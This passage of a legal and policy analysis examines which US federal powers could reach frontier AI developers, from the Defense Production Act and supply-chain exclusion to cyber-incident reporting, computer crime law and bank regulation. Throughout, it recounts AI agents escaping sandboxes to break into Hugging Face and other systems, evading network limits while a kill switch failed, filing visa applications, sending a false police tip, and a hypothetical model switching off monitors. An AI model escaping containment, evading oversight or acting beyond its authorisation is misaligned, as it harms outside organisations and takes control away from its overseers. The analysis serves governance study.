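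*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a note by the law firm Steptoe, describes the evidence the majority accepted. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Lin's ruling gives a more innocent account of what appear to be the same events. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation. The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, which is much easier for the government to show.

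On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation.

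### Powers to obtain a model as well as restrict it

The main objection to relying on these powers is that Congress wrote them for military supply, government purchasing and foreign policy, and none of them requires a model to be safe.

| Power | Coverage | Trigger | Standard | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | Companies in general | A need for information under the Act | Complete and truthful answers | Compulsory reports and inspections |
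| Title I | Suppliers of materials, services and facilities | A national defence need | Compliance with the government's priorities | Priority orders and allocation |
| IEEPA | Property with a foreign interest | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Compliance with the president's restrictions | Blocked or restricted transactions |
| Supply chain law (§ 4713) | Suppliers of information technology to federal agencies | A finding of supply chain risk | A reasonable judgement about national security | Exclusion from contracts |

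An official can therefore use these powers to get a model without its developer's restrictions as easily as to make the model safer. Within four months in 2026, the government threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usual limits and then used export law to restrict access to two other Claude models. CEPA sees a pattern of the administration increasing pressure each time Anthropic refuses a request. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the September ruling may let agencies exclude other American suppliers whose limits on use conflict with the government's needs. Developers that want federal contracts would then have a reason to drop such limits.

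Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, arguing that the military can't depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't justify making a developer remove restrictions it considers necessary for safety.

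The objection is weakest against section 705, because answering questions doesn't require a developer to supply its model to anyone. The government could misuse the answers, but it needs information about a model to assess the model's dangers.

### The three test cases

In the pathogen case, a reporting rule like the one BIS proposed could have given Commerce the developer's alarming test results before release, but Section 705 would not have let Commerce stop the release. Title I might let the government divert the developer's computing power to other work, but this would be an untested use of the Act. IEEPA would not help against an American novice using an American model.

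Quarterly reports would probably have come too late to prevent the break-in. A report covering April to June, when the first warning signs appeared, would have reached Commerce only in July, the month of the break-in, and OpenAI would then have had 30 days to answer Commerce's questions. Section 705 would be more useful after a break-in, when Commerce could demand records and inspect OpenAI's premises. The Pentagon could perhaps also exclude OpenAI's models as a supply chain risk, since the September ruling did not require hostile intent, but exclusion would not make the company fix its sandbox.

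Section 705 suits the internal-model case better than any power discussed so far. Commerce could ask every large developer whether its staff had seen a model evade oversight, even if the company had never sold or exported that model. But the Act must be in force, and the administration must want to ask. If a developer answered yes, Commerce would learn of the danger in time but could not use section 705 to make the company stop using the model.

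## Critical infrastructure and cybersecurity powers

The government can use the Defense Production Act to ask what a model can do. Infrastructure security law covers the organisations that a model, or someone using it, might attack. Some agencies can order power companies and the operators of pipelines and nuclear plants to defend against hackers, and the same defences work whether the hacker is a person or an AI agent.

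A 2001 statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy divides it into 16 sectors, including energy, healthcare, financial services and information technology (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026).

Congress gave some critical infrastructure sectors a regulator with binding powers and left others mostly to voluntary cooperation, so a company in one of these sectors isn't necessarily subject to federal security rules. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to fill one of these gaps by telling states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states sued, a federal appeals court paused the policy, and the agency withdrew it that October.

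### Regulators that can give orders

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps all 16 critical infrastructure sectors but can order very few companies to do anything. It publishes warnings, offers security tests and can subpoena an internet provider to identify the owner of a vulnerable system so that it can warn the owner. Its binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies. CISA used to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants, but Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023.

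Three other regulators have stronger powers over the companies they oversee:

| Regulator | Who must comply | What it can require | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Mandatory reliability standards, including cybersecurity | Fines of over $1 million a day for each violation |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Operators of pipelines, railways, airlines and airports | Regulations and immediate security directives | Civil penalties |
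| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Companies licensed to run reactors or hold nuclear material | Licence conditions, including protection of reactor safety systems from cyberattack | Suspension or loss of the licence |

An industry body drafts the grid standards, and FERC approves them or sends them back. One standard gives a utility 35 days to assess a new security patch and another 35 days to install it or plan a different precaution. That may be too slow against AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face three days after setting up their new message board.

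An AI developer might count as a user of the grid because its data centres draw so much power. In July 2024, a fault in Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup power at once, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. FERC could plausibly use its standards to govern how data centres connect and disconnect, but it would find it very hard to justify rules on the models running inside them.

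TSA can act faster because it can issue a directive without public comment if it decides that transport security requires immediate action. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the largest fuel pipeline to the East Coast for several days. TSA soon ordered major pipeline operators to report incidents, and later ordered specific protections. The statute doesn't clearly limit who can receive a directive, so TSA could try sending one to a developer whose model people were using to attack pipelines. But a court would probably object that Congress put TSA in charge of transport, not software.

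The NRC has the strongest power of the three because nobody can run a reactor without its permission. An AI developer that buys all of a reactor's electricity is only a customer and doesn't need an NRC licence. Even a developer that ran its own reactor would need a licence for the reactor but not for the model it powered.

Utilities can pass some of their duties on to suppliers, including AI suppliers, by contract. But none of these three regulators has clear authority to order a developer to make its model safer.

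### The 2022 reporting statute

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, codified in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, created the most important new duty. A "covered entity" that experiences a serious cyber incident must tell CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred. It must also report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule and held public meetings on it in June 2026. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates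 Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

Only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A company like Hugging Face can therefore choose whether to tell the government that AI agents broke into its computers, while a federal civilian agency would have to report it.

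The largest AI developers would probably be covered entities. The proposal covers any organisation in the 16 sectors that is too large to be a small business or that meets criteria for its sector (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). The size test would cover software publishers with more than $47 million in revenue, according to the law firm Venable (2024). OpenAI's revenue is over 500 times that if West Virginia's figure of $25 billion is right. Many people at CISA's meetings wanted the agency to drop the size test. If it does, a developer that provides information technology services to the federal government might still be covered.

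### Reports from the victim

Even a developer that is a covered entity would not have to report that its agents had attacked someone else, because the duty falls on the organisation that "experiences" the incident. In the July 2026 incident, that organisation was Hugging Face.

OpenAI might still have had to report that its agents later gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. Under the proposal, a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability makes an incident reportable, and this access could well qualify. The report would have had to identify whoever OpenAI reasonably believed was responsible and describe the weaknesses they had exploited, so CISA could have learned about the agents from it.

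OpenAI would have had some grounds for not reporting the incident. The statute excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of a system's owner, such as a security test. OpenAI had asked its agents to practise hacking, though not to take over a research cluster. A report would also not have been due until 22 July, 72 hours after OpenAI's alert on 19 July and a day after the company told the public.

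Relying on victims to report attacks works badly if they don't notice them. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during hacking evaluations. Two of the three had not detected the intrusions, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Anthropic found them by reviewing its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. The 2022 statute would not have required Anthropic to report the intrusions, and the two organisations that were unaware of them could not have reported them.

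The statute also leaves out near misses, because the U.S. Code excludes an event that "imminently, but not actually," endangers information or a computer system. An agent that escaped its sandbox and reached the internet without harming any system might therefore not be reportable. OpenAI's warning signs in May 2026, which could have given the government time to act before the attack on Hugging Face, would probably have raised this question.

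If a covered entity doesn't report an incident, CISA can ask it for information, issue a subpoena and refer the matter to the attorney general. But the statute restricts regulators' use of a report's contents as the basis for enforcement. Fein and colleagues list this restriction among the protections for companies that report. It gives companies a good reason to be honest, but an agency that learned of a dangerous model from a report would need other evidence before it could punish the developer. CISA could warn other possible victims but would have no power to halt the developer's tests.

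European law has a similar gap, although it directly requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI has found that the attack on Hugging Face may not have to be reported under this rule. The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents mainly by their results, such as death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The agents did too little damage to fit that definition easily. In August 2026, LawAI's head of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called for mandatory reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and more information about internal deployments (LawAI, 2026).

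### Developers as critical infrastructure

Frontier AI developers and their data centres probably already belong to the information technology sector of critical infrastructure, though they have no sector of their own. The government could give them a more specific designation without new legislation. In January 2017, the secretary of homeland security designated election systems as critical infrastructure. The designation gave state officials priority when they asked for federal security help, but it didn't give the department power to regulate elections.

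A similar designation for AI could bring developers security advice and intelligence about foreign hackers, which would help against one important danger, the theft of model weights. But its purpose would be to protect developers from attackers, and it would not require them to prevent their models from harming others.

Creating a new AI sector might not extend the reporting statute's coverage. The statute defines the sectors by reference to a 2013 presidential directive, so a company that belonged only to a sector created later could argue that the statute did not cover it. This matters little for developers that already belong to the information technology sector.

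The government has been cautious about such designations. President Obama's 2013 order on infrastructure cybersecurity, for example, told the Department of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyberattack could have catastrophic effects, but barred it from including commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. The developer of a popular chatbot would have a strong argument that this exclusion applied to it.

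### Intentional access under the computer crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It bans intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and either obtaining information or recklessly causing damage. It also bans knowingly sending code with intent to cause damage.

A prosecutor could easily prove much of the break-in case. The law protects practically any computer connected to the internet, Hugging Face had not authorised the access, and the agents obtained credentials and data. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the same conduct by a human would probably fall under the law. But the prosecutor would have difficulty finding a person or company that intended the break-in.

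The agents can't be defendants, since an AI system is neither a person nor a company. Some of them noted that the attack was probably outside the assignment. If a human employee had noted the same thing, it would be strong evidence of intent, and OpenAI could be criminally liable if the employee committed the crime partly for the company's benefit. According to Cohen and colleagues, no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

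The prosecutor would therefore look for intent among OpenAI's staff. The staff intended the agents to hack the exercises inside a sandbox, which is lawful. To convict the company of unauthorised access, the prosecutor would normally have to prove that someone there also intended the agents to enter another organisation's computers. In 1986 Congress changed the required mental state from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to protect people who accidentally accessed someone else's files.

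Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor could rely on recklessness, because OpenAI deliberately reduced the models' safeguards while leaving them indirectly connected to the internet. But the provision they cite requires intentional access, and recklessness applies only to the damage. Evidence that OpenAI was reckless with its sandbox would not prove that it intended its agents to access Hugging Face.

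The main precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that copied itself from computer to computer and accidentally crashed many of them. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, even if he had not intended the damage. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asks how OpenAI's case is different, since Morris's program was also an experiment that escaped the lab. But Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had built a sandbox to keep its agents out of them.

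A 2021 case against Porsche is limited as a precedent in the same way. The court let a claim proceed from a car owner who alleged that a remote software update had damaged his car. Porsche had not meant to cause damage, but it had deliberately sent the update to the car.

The law works better when a company sends an agent somewhere on purpose. In March 2026, a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help customers shop on Amazon, according to Wu (2026). Perplexity intended its agent to visit Amazon, so the dispute was about whether the visits were permitted.

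The case against OpenAI would be much stronger if an employee had watched the agents enter Hugging Face and left them running, because a prosecutor could then argue that the company intended the access from that moment. OpenAI says it discovered the problem only on 19 July. The earlier warning signs are good evidence of carelessness but poor evidence of intent. A developer that repeated the test without fixing the weakness would find it harder to claim that it had not expected the result.

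### Civil suits and enforcement

Hugging Face could sue for its losses under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it would have to prove a violation, including the required intent. Cohen and colleagues think a civil claim might rest on recklessness or foreseeability. However, the Act bars civil claims under it for negligent software design, and OpenAI would argue that Hugging Face's claim is of this kind.

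An ordinary negligence suit under state law looks more promising because it doesn't require intent. The plaintiff would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that showing this should become easier if such incidents become more common. By late August, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, so developers can no longer credibly call these incidents unforeseeable.

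President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize enforcement against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order can change which cases prosecutors choose, but they must still prove intent.

Hugging Face contacted law enforcement after detecting the intrusion, according to the legal news site Above the Law. The known government actions that followed, including the FTC's investigation and California's lawsuit, were civil. Prosecutors may be conducting a criminal investigation without public knowledge, because grand jury proceedings are secret.

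Congress could make it a crime to release or run a dangerous AI system recklessly. Mishcon de Reya identifies the lack of such an offence as a possible gap in British computer crime law, and the American statute has a similar gap. A new offence would still apply mostly after an attack, but developers could be prosecuted for recklessness even if they had not wanted their agents to break in.

### Defending the targets

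Infrastructure regulators are good at making targets harder to attack. A utility with separate control systems and tested backups is safer against every attacker, including one using a foreign model or downloaded weights that no American agency can control. The regulator doesn't have to know which model is dangerous or what its developer intended.

Relying on this alone is weak because an attacker needs only one success. If 1,000 utilities each had an independent 99 percent chance of repelling an attack, the chance of all of them repelling it would be about 0.004 percent. Better containment at one developer would protect all 1,000 from that developer's agents, as well as organisations like Hugging Face that have no security regulator. The infrastructure agencies can't require such containment, and LawAI's broad inventory of powers over frontier models includes neither these agencies' powers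 nor the computer crime law.

### The three test cases

In the pathogen case, these powers offer almost no protection, because the novice doesn't need to hack anything and the developer hasn't experienced a cyber incident. Better computer security could keep hospitals running during an outbreak, but it would not prevent people from falling ill.

None of these agencies could have prevented the break-in, because no regulator could order Hugging Face to strengthen its defences or OpenAI to repair its sandbox. The reporting rule was not yet in force and would not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Prosecutors could investigate afterwards, but a conviction would be unlikely without evidence that someone at OpenAI intended the access. If the agents had attacked a power company, mandatory standards might have stopped them or limited the damage.

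The internal-model case has no outside victim, and a developer doesn't commit a hacking crime by running a model on its own computers. Once the reporting rule takes effect, a developer might have to tell CISA that its model had switched off a monitor, but only if doing so seriously compromised the company's systems and the developer regarded the action as unauthorised. A model that merely behaved differently when it detected a monitor would not have caused a cyber incident. Even after receiving a full report, CISA could not order the developer to stop using the model.

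## Reaching developers through rules on the businesses that use their models

No infrastructure regulator clearly has the authority to order an AI developer to make its model safer, but an agency may still have authority over the developer's customers. If the agency holds a bank or a power company responsible for the software it uses, that company has a reason to ask the developer for test results, audits or a safer product. The company can also write those demands into its contract, then sue or leave if the developer doesn't meet them.

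### Bank regulators

This method is most advanced in banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervise state-chartered ones. Under their *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), a bank that hires an outside company remains responsible for doing the work safely and legally. The bank should investigate the supplier before signing a contract and monitor it afterwards. The contract would typically give the bank the right to audit the supplier, have problems fixed and be told about security breaches. It should also let the bank end the contract without penalty if the bank's regulator formally tells it to.

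The guidance isn't binding law, but banks have good reason to follow it because examiners review how each bank manages its suppliers, and their findings can affect the bank's official rating.

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, bank regulators can also directly regulate and examine certain services that another company performs for a bank, as if the bank were doing the work itself. The Act covers bookkeeping, statistical work and similar functions. A model that screens payments for fraud would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a general chatbot that helps staff write emails would. In 2019, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon cloud computing facility in Virginia, where they could reportedly read some documents only on Amazon's laptops.

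Regulators have been slower to say what they expect from banks that use frontier models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced revised guidance in April on how banks should check their models. The guidance left out generative AI and AI agents because they were new and changing quickly. The OCC also said it would not criticise banks for failing to follow the guidance.

Examiners were asking banks about AI anyway. By June, they were asking about AI suppliers, subcontractors and "kill switches", according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported questions about whether banks could stop their AI agents from exceeding their authority. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. On 4 November, the OCC gave examiners a framework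 for reviewing generative AI and agents but said it created no new requirements, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*. Most of these questions are about the bank's control of its own AI systems, so a bank could answer them well without knowing how the developer contains models that the developer is still testing.

### Utilities, medical devices and federal purchasing

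Since October 2020, a mandatory grid standard has required many power companies to plan for cybersecurity risks from their suppliers. The plan must cover, among other things, how suppliers will disclose known vulnerabilities and how the power company will check that software is genuine. The standard applies only to computer systems that could seriously affect the grid, so it would not normally cover a chatbot in the billing office. The power company must carry out its plan, but that duty does not extend to the actual contract terms or to whether the supplier keeps to them. This means a developer can refuse a power company's request without either company breaking the standard.

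The FDA can be more demanding because many medical devices need its permission before sale. A company that builds a device on an outside model is responsible for the whole device, and the FDA can ask for evidence that the device works safely for its intended patients. A developer that won't share trade secrets with the device maker can send them to the FDA in a confidential master file, which the device maker's application can cite. Banks have no equally established way around a developer's secrecy. But the FDA would be assessing the device's medical use, and if it refused permission, the developer could still sell the same model for other uses.

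As a customer, the federal government can set its own terms for AI models, and it already does so for political bias. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14319 bars agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". A similar order could require developers to share their biological weapons test results. A developer could still refuse and lose the sale, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms.

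### Supplying the means of deception

Under an FTC legal theory, when a customer deceives consumers, the supplier is liable for providing the means.

In September 2024, the FTC used this theory against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The FTC also alleged that the service was unfair. Rytr settled, and the final order that December banned it from selling any service for writing reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented.

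A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC cancelled the order, as MLex's *US FTC sets aside Rytr order, says it unduly burdens AI innovation* reported on 22 December 2025. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says the original complaint never alleged that anyone had published the reviews, or that Rytr knew they were being used to deceive people. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the FTC's first action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to reconsider orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.

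The FTC still accepts that a supplier can be liable if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive consumers. A general-purpose model has too many honest uses to be inherently deceptive. But a developer that gave deployers false safety claims to repeat to the public could be liable for providing deceptive marketing material.

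Even a broader version of the theory would do little about catastrophic risk. A novice who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen isn't deceiving consumers, so the developer hasn't supplied the means of deception. The unfairness claim against Rytr was more relevant because it concerned a product that other people might misuse. The FTC rejected that claim for lack of evidence that injury was likely, and added that almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses.

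### What a $20 million customer can demand

Suppose a bank pays $20 million a year to a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, and asks for the results of the developer's safety tests. The contract is only 0.04 percent of the developer's revenue, so losing it would hardly affect the developer.

The bank would have more influence if it made the request together with 124 others that had similar contracts, because their combined $2.5 billion would be 5 percent of the developer's revenue. The table shows what each request might produce.

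| Who asks | What they could probably obtain | What they would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| One bank | Published safety reports, a standard security audit and notice of breaches affecting its data | Unpublished test results, how well the developer ran the tests, and the safety of unreleased models |
| 125 banks together | A shared outside audit of the model, perhaps with some unpublished results | Unreleased models and most dangers unrelated to banking |
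| Their regulator | Records and inspections of the services the banks use | Work the developer does not perform for banks |

A single bank can also run its own tests, such as trying to trick an AI customer service agent into revealing someone's account details, but the results may be out of date once the developer updates the model.

The group does better partly because its members can share costs. A $30 million outside safety audit would exceed the value of one bank's entire contract but equal only 1.2 percent of the group's spending. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC accept that banks may gain from negotiating together, provided they comply with antitrust law. A certification scheme could have a similar effect, because the developer would prove its safety once instead of separately to each customer. The American Bankers Association asked the White House to encourage voluntary schemes of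 this kind, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025).

If the Bank Service Company Act covers the service, the regulator can demand access without bargaining for it, and can take enforcement action over unsafe practices by the bank or its supplier. But the Act covers the work done for banks, so an examiner who asked for virology tests would have to explain how they relate to the safety of a payment system.

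Banks also want regulators to expect less of them when they deal with the largest suppliers. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Leading Banking and Fintech Groups Outline Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026), four industry groups asked examiners not to criticise banks for failing to obtain information that is "not commercially available". The request is reasonable for a small bank, which can't force a large developer to disclose anything. But the developer decides what is commercially available, so it could avoid pressure to disclose information by refusing to give it to any customer. The association also suggested that regulators use the Bank Service Company Act to deal with suppliers directly, which would avoid this problem.

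### When customer pressure works

Customer pressure is most likely to change a developer's practices when a regulator will hold the customer responsible, the customer can switch to a comparable supplier, and the risk appears in the customer's own use of the model. Data privacy meets all three conditions. Banks must by law protect their clients' information, several developers compete for their business, and a leak would hurt the bank itself. Large developers now commonly promise not to train models on business customers' data by default. Regulation probably isn't the only reason, since these customers also want to protect their own secrets.

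Rules on the businesses that use a model do little to make its developer limit dangerous general capabilities. A bank that uses a model to answer questions about mortgages has little reason to test the model on virology. Even if the bank objected to the model's virology capabilities, the developer could block biology questions in the bank's version and leave the public version unchanged, so a novice could still ask them there.

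Switching suppliers may not help either. If every frontier developer refuses to disclose its test results, the bank can only accept the risk or use a less capable model. And if a developer never sells a model, there are no customers to make demands about it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a bank can run the model on its own servers without negotiating a contract. Regulators can tell the bank to test the model or stop using it, but this doesn't affect anyone else's copy. Still, regulating how American banks use a model can protect them even when its developer is abroad. Khaleej Times reports that examiners have asked banks whether they use Chinese AI technology.

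### The case for regulating uses

Supporters of regulating how businesses use models argue that the same model can be harmless in one business and dangerous in another, so the government should regulate the business where harm might occur. A bank examiner knows what an illegal loan refusal looks like and doesn't have to regulate everyone else who uses the model. This approach also leaves developers free to experiment. The argument is a good one when the harm is an illegal loan refusal or a leaked account number.

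Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reply in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that some of the worst risks begin during training. A business that uses a model usually can't tell whether training has made the model deceptive, and couldn't repair it even if it knew. The business may even be the victim. If the danger is that the model will blackmail the business, a rule on responsible use makes little sense.

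They also doubt that rules on use cost less. They cite a Texas bill, under serious consideration until March 2025, that would have required deployers to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. By their reading, an employer might have had to assess a social media site's algorithm before advertising a job there. But the bill was mainly about discrimination and covered simple algorithms as well as frontier models. A narrower rule for banks that let AI agents move money would cost much less.

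Costs can still add up when many deployers check the same model. If 4,000 banks each spent $50,000 checking it, they would spend $200 million in total, and most would rely on the same documents from the developer. Inspecting the developer once could be cheaper and more thorough. This is one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the largest developers as companies. Banks would still need to check their own systems, because a safe model can become dangerous when a bank gives it too much access.

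A rule can also hold a deployer responsible for something only the developer can fix. In July 2026, the FTC proposed treating undisclosed "distortion" of AI answers as deception. Arnold & Porter warns that the proposal could expose a company that adapts a leading model for its customers to liability, even if the company can't control many of the model's features.

### The three test cases

In the pathogen case, rules on banks, utilities and device makers would not help, because the novice gets his advice directly from the developer's public product. Federal purchasing is more likely to help, because the government cares about biological weapons whatever it uses a model for. It could refuse to buy from developers that won't share their pathogen tests before release, but a developer could give up the sale and release the model anyway.

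OpenAI's customers could not have prevented the break-in. An internal research model that they weren't using was mainly responsible, and an ordinary contract would not have let them inspect its sandbox. They have more reason to ask about containment now, because the agents also compromised part of OpenAI's network, and customers trust the company with their data. Banks could reduce the risk of another break-in by making better containment a condition of their contracts.

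Customers have almost no influence over a developer's internal model, since they don't know it exists. A bank examiner might have grounds to ask about the model if the developer used it to write or maintain software that banks relied on. But the examiner would first need to suspect a problem, and would have much clearer authority over the service provided to banks than over the developer's research.

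## Training and internal use before any release

Bank examiners can ask about the AI services a bank buys, but a developer may use its most capable model for months before selling it to anyone. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) gives both examples and adds that companies may never release some models.

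Most of the statutes covered so far apply only after a sale, an export or an injury, or when an injury to consumers is likely. A developer can train a dangerous model and use it for AI research without any of these happening. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the problem to three assumptions borrowed from product regulation: development ends before deployment begins, the risk comes from outside users, and a company's duties start when its product enters the market. The paper covers laws and bills written for AI, but its description fits the older statutes even better because many of them are product laws.

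### The triggers compared

The claim that federal law ignores everything before release is too strong, because a few powers don't depend on a release.

| Trigger | Powers that depend on it | Whether training or internal use meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or distribution | Product recalls, most medical device rules | Generally no |
| Actual or likely injury to consumers | FTC unfairness | Only if the work endangers people outside the company |
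| Export | Export controls | Only if controlled technology goes abroad or to foreign staff |
| A customer under federal supervision | Banking and utility rules | Only for services the customer buys |
| Knowledge or intent | Weapons and computer crimes | Rarely |
| A serious cyber incident | The 2022 reporting statute, once in force | Only if the model compromises the developer's own systems |
| Secret nuclear information | Atomic Energy Act | Yes, if the model produces it |
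| A government need for information | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Yes, if the Act is in force |
| A misleading statement to investors | Securities law | Yes, if the statement concerns the internal model |
| A serious physical hazard to employees | Workplace safety law | Only if the model endangers staff physically |

Foreign employees' access to the weights can be a deemed export, but an export order leaves their American colleagues free to carry on.

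Securities law is a more promising exception because its ban on fraud covers private companies as well as listed ones. Suppose a developer raises money by telling investors that its internal models are under control when its managers know that one has been switching off monitors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could sue if a reasonable investor would consider that fact important. The SEC would have a harder case if the developer had said nothing, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading statements to investors.

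Publicly traded companies must disclose more than private ones, including their main risks. Under a 2023 SEC rule, they must also report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule concerns the company's own systems and information, so it applies more clearly to a compromised research cluster than to an attack on someone else.

The SEC also bars companies from obstructing employees who want to tell it about possible securities violations. In the internal-model case, the government could first hear of the problem from such an employee. But the SEC protects investors, and a developer could satisfy it by disclosing the danger while still using the model.

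Workplace safety law also applies without a sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure employees. This duty can cover hazards that are central to the business. In *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld a citation against a marine park after a killer whale killed its trainer. A model that controlled laboratory robots might create a similar hazard. But most people at an AI developer work at a screen, and a model that deceives them puts them in no more physical danger than the public.

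The government would struggle to extend the 1970 Act to cover the public. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked a rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19 or regularly tested. It held that Congress had authorised OSHA to set workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures.

### Harm that leaves the building during a test

Agencies have more grounds to act when an injury occurs outside the company, and AI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face and other outside organisations during tests in 2026. Anthropic's models reached the internet from misconfigured test environments in the three intrusions it disclosed in late July, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*.

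On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but that the automatic kill switch then failed. The training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

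OpenAI responded by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models and their use with software tools. This was the company's second pause of the summer. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security improvements it had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The September incident did far less damage than that attack, but it is better evidence about control because staff knew what the model was doing and still couldn't stop it promptly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) had warned in June that delays like this could make an otherwise sound safeguard ineffective.

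In the same week, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed American government websites and posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Australia's prime minister revealed that the agents had also breached a government portal for health statistics. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents that it considered less severe. Its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website, 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). The department didn't process the applications because they were incomplete. On 18 July 2026, another model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter caught it before investigators saw it. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told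 the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

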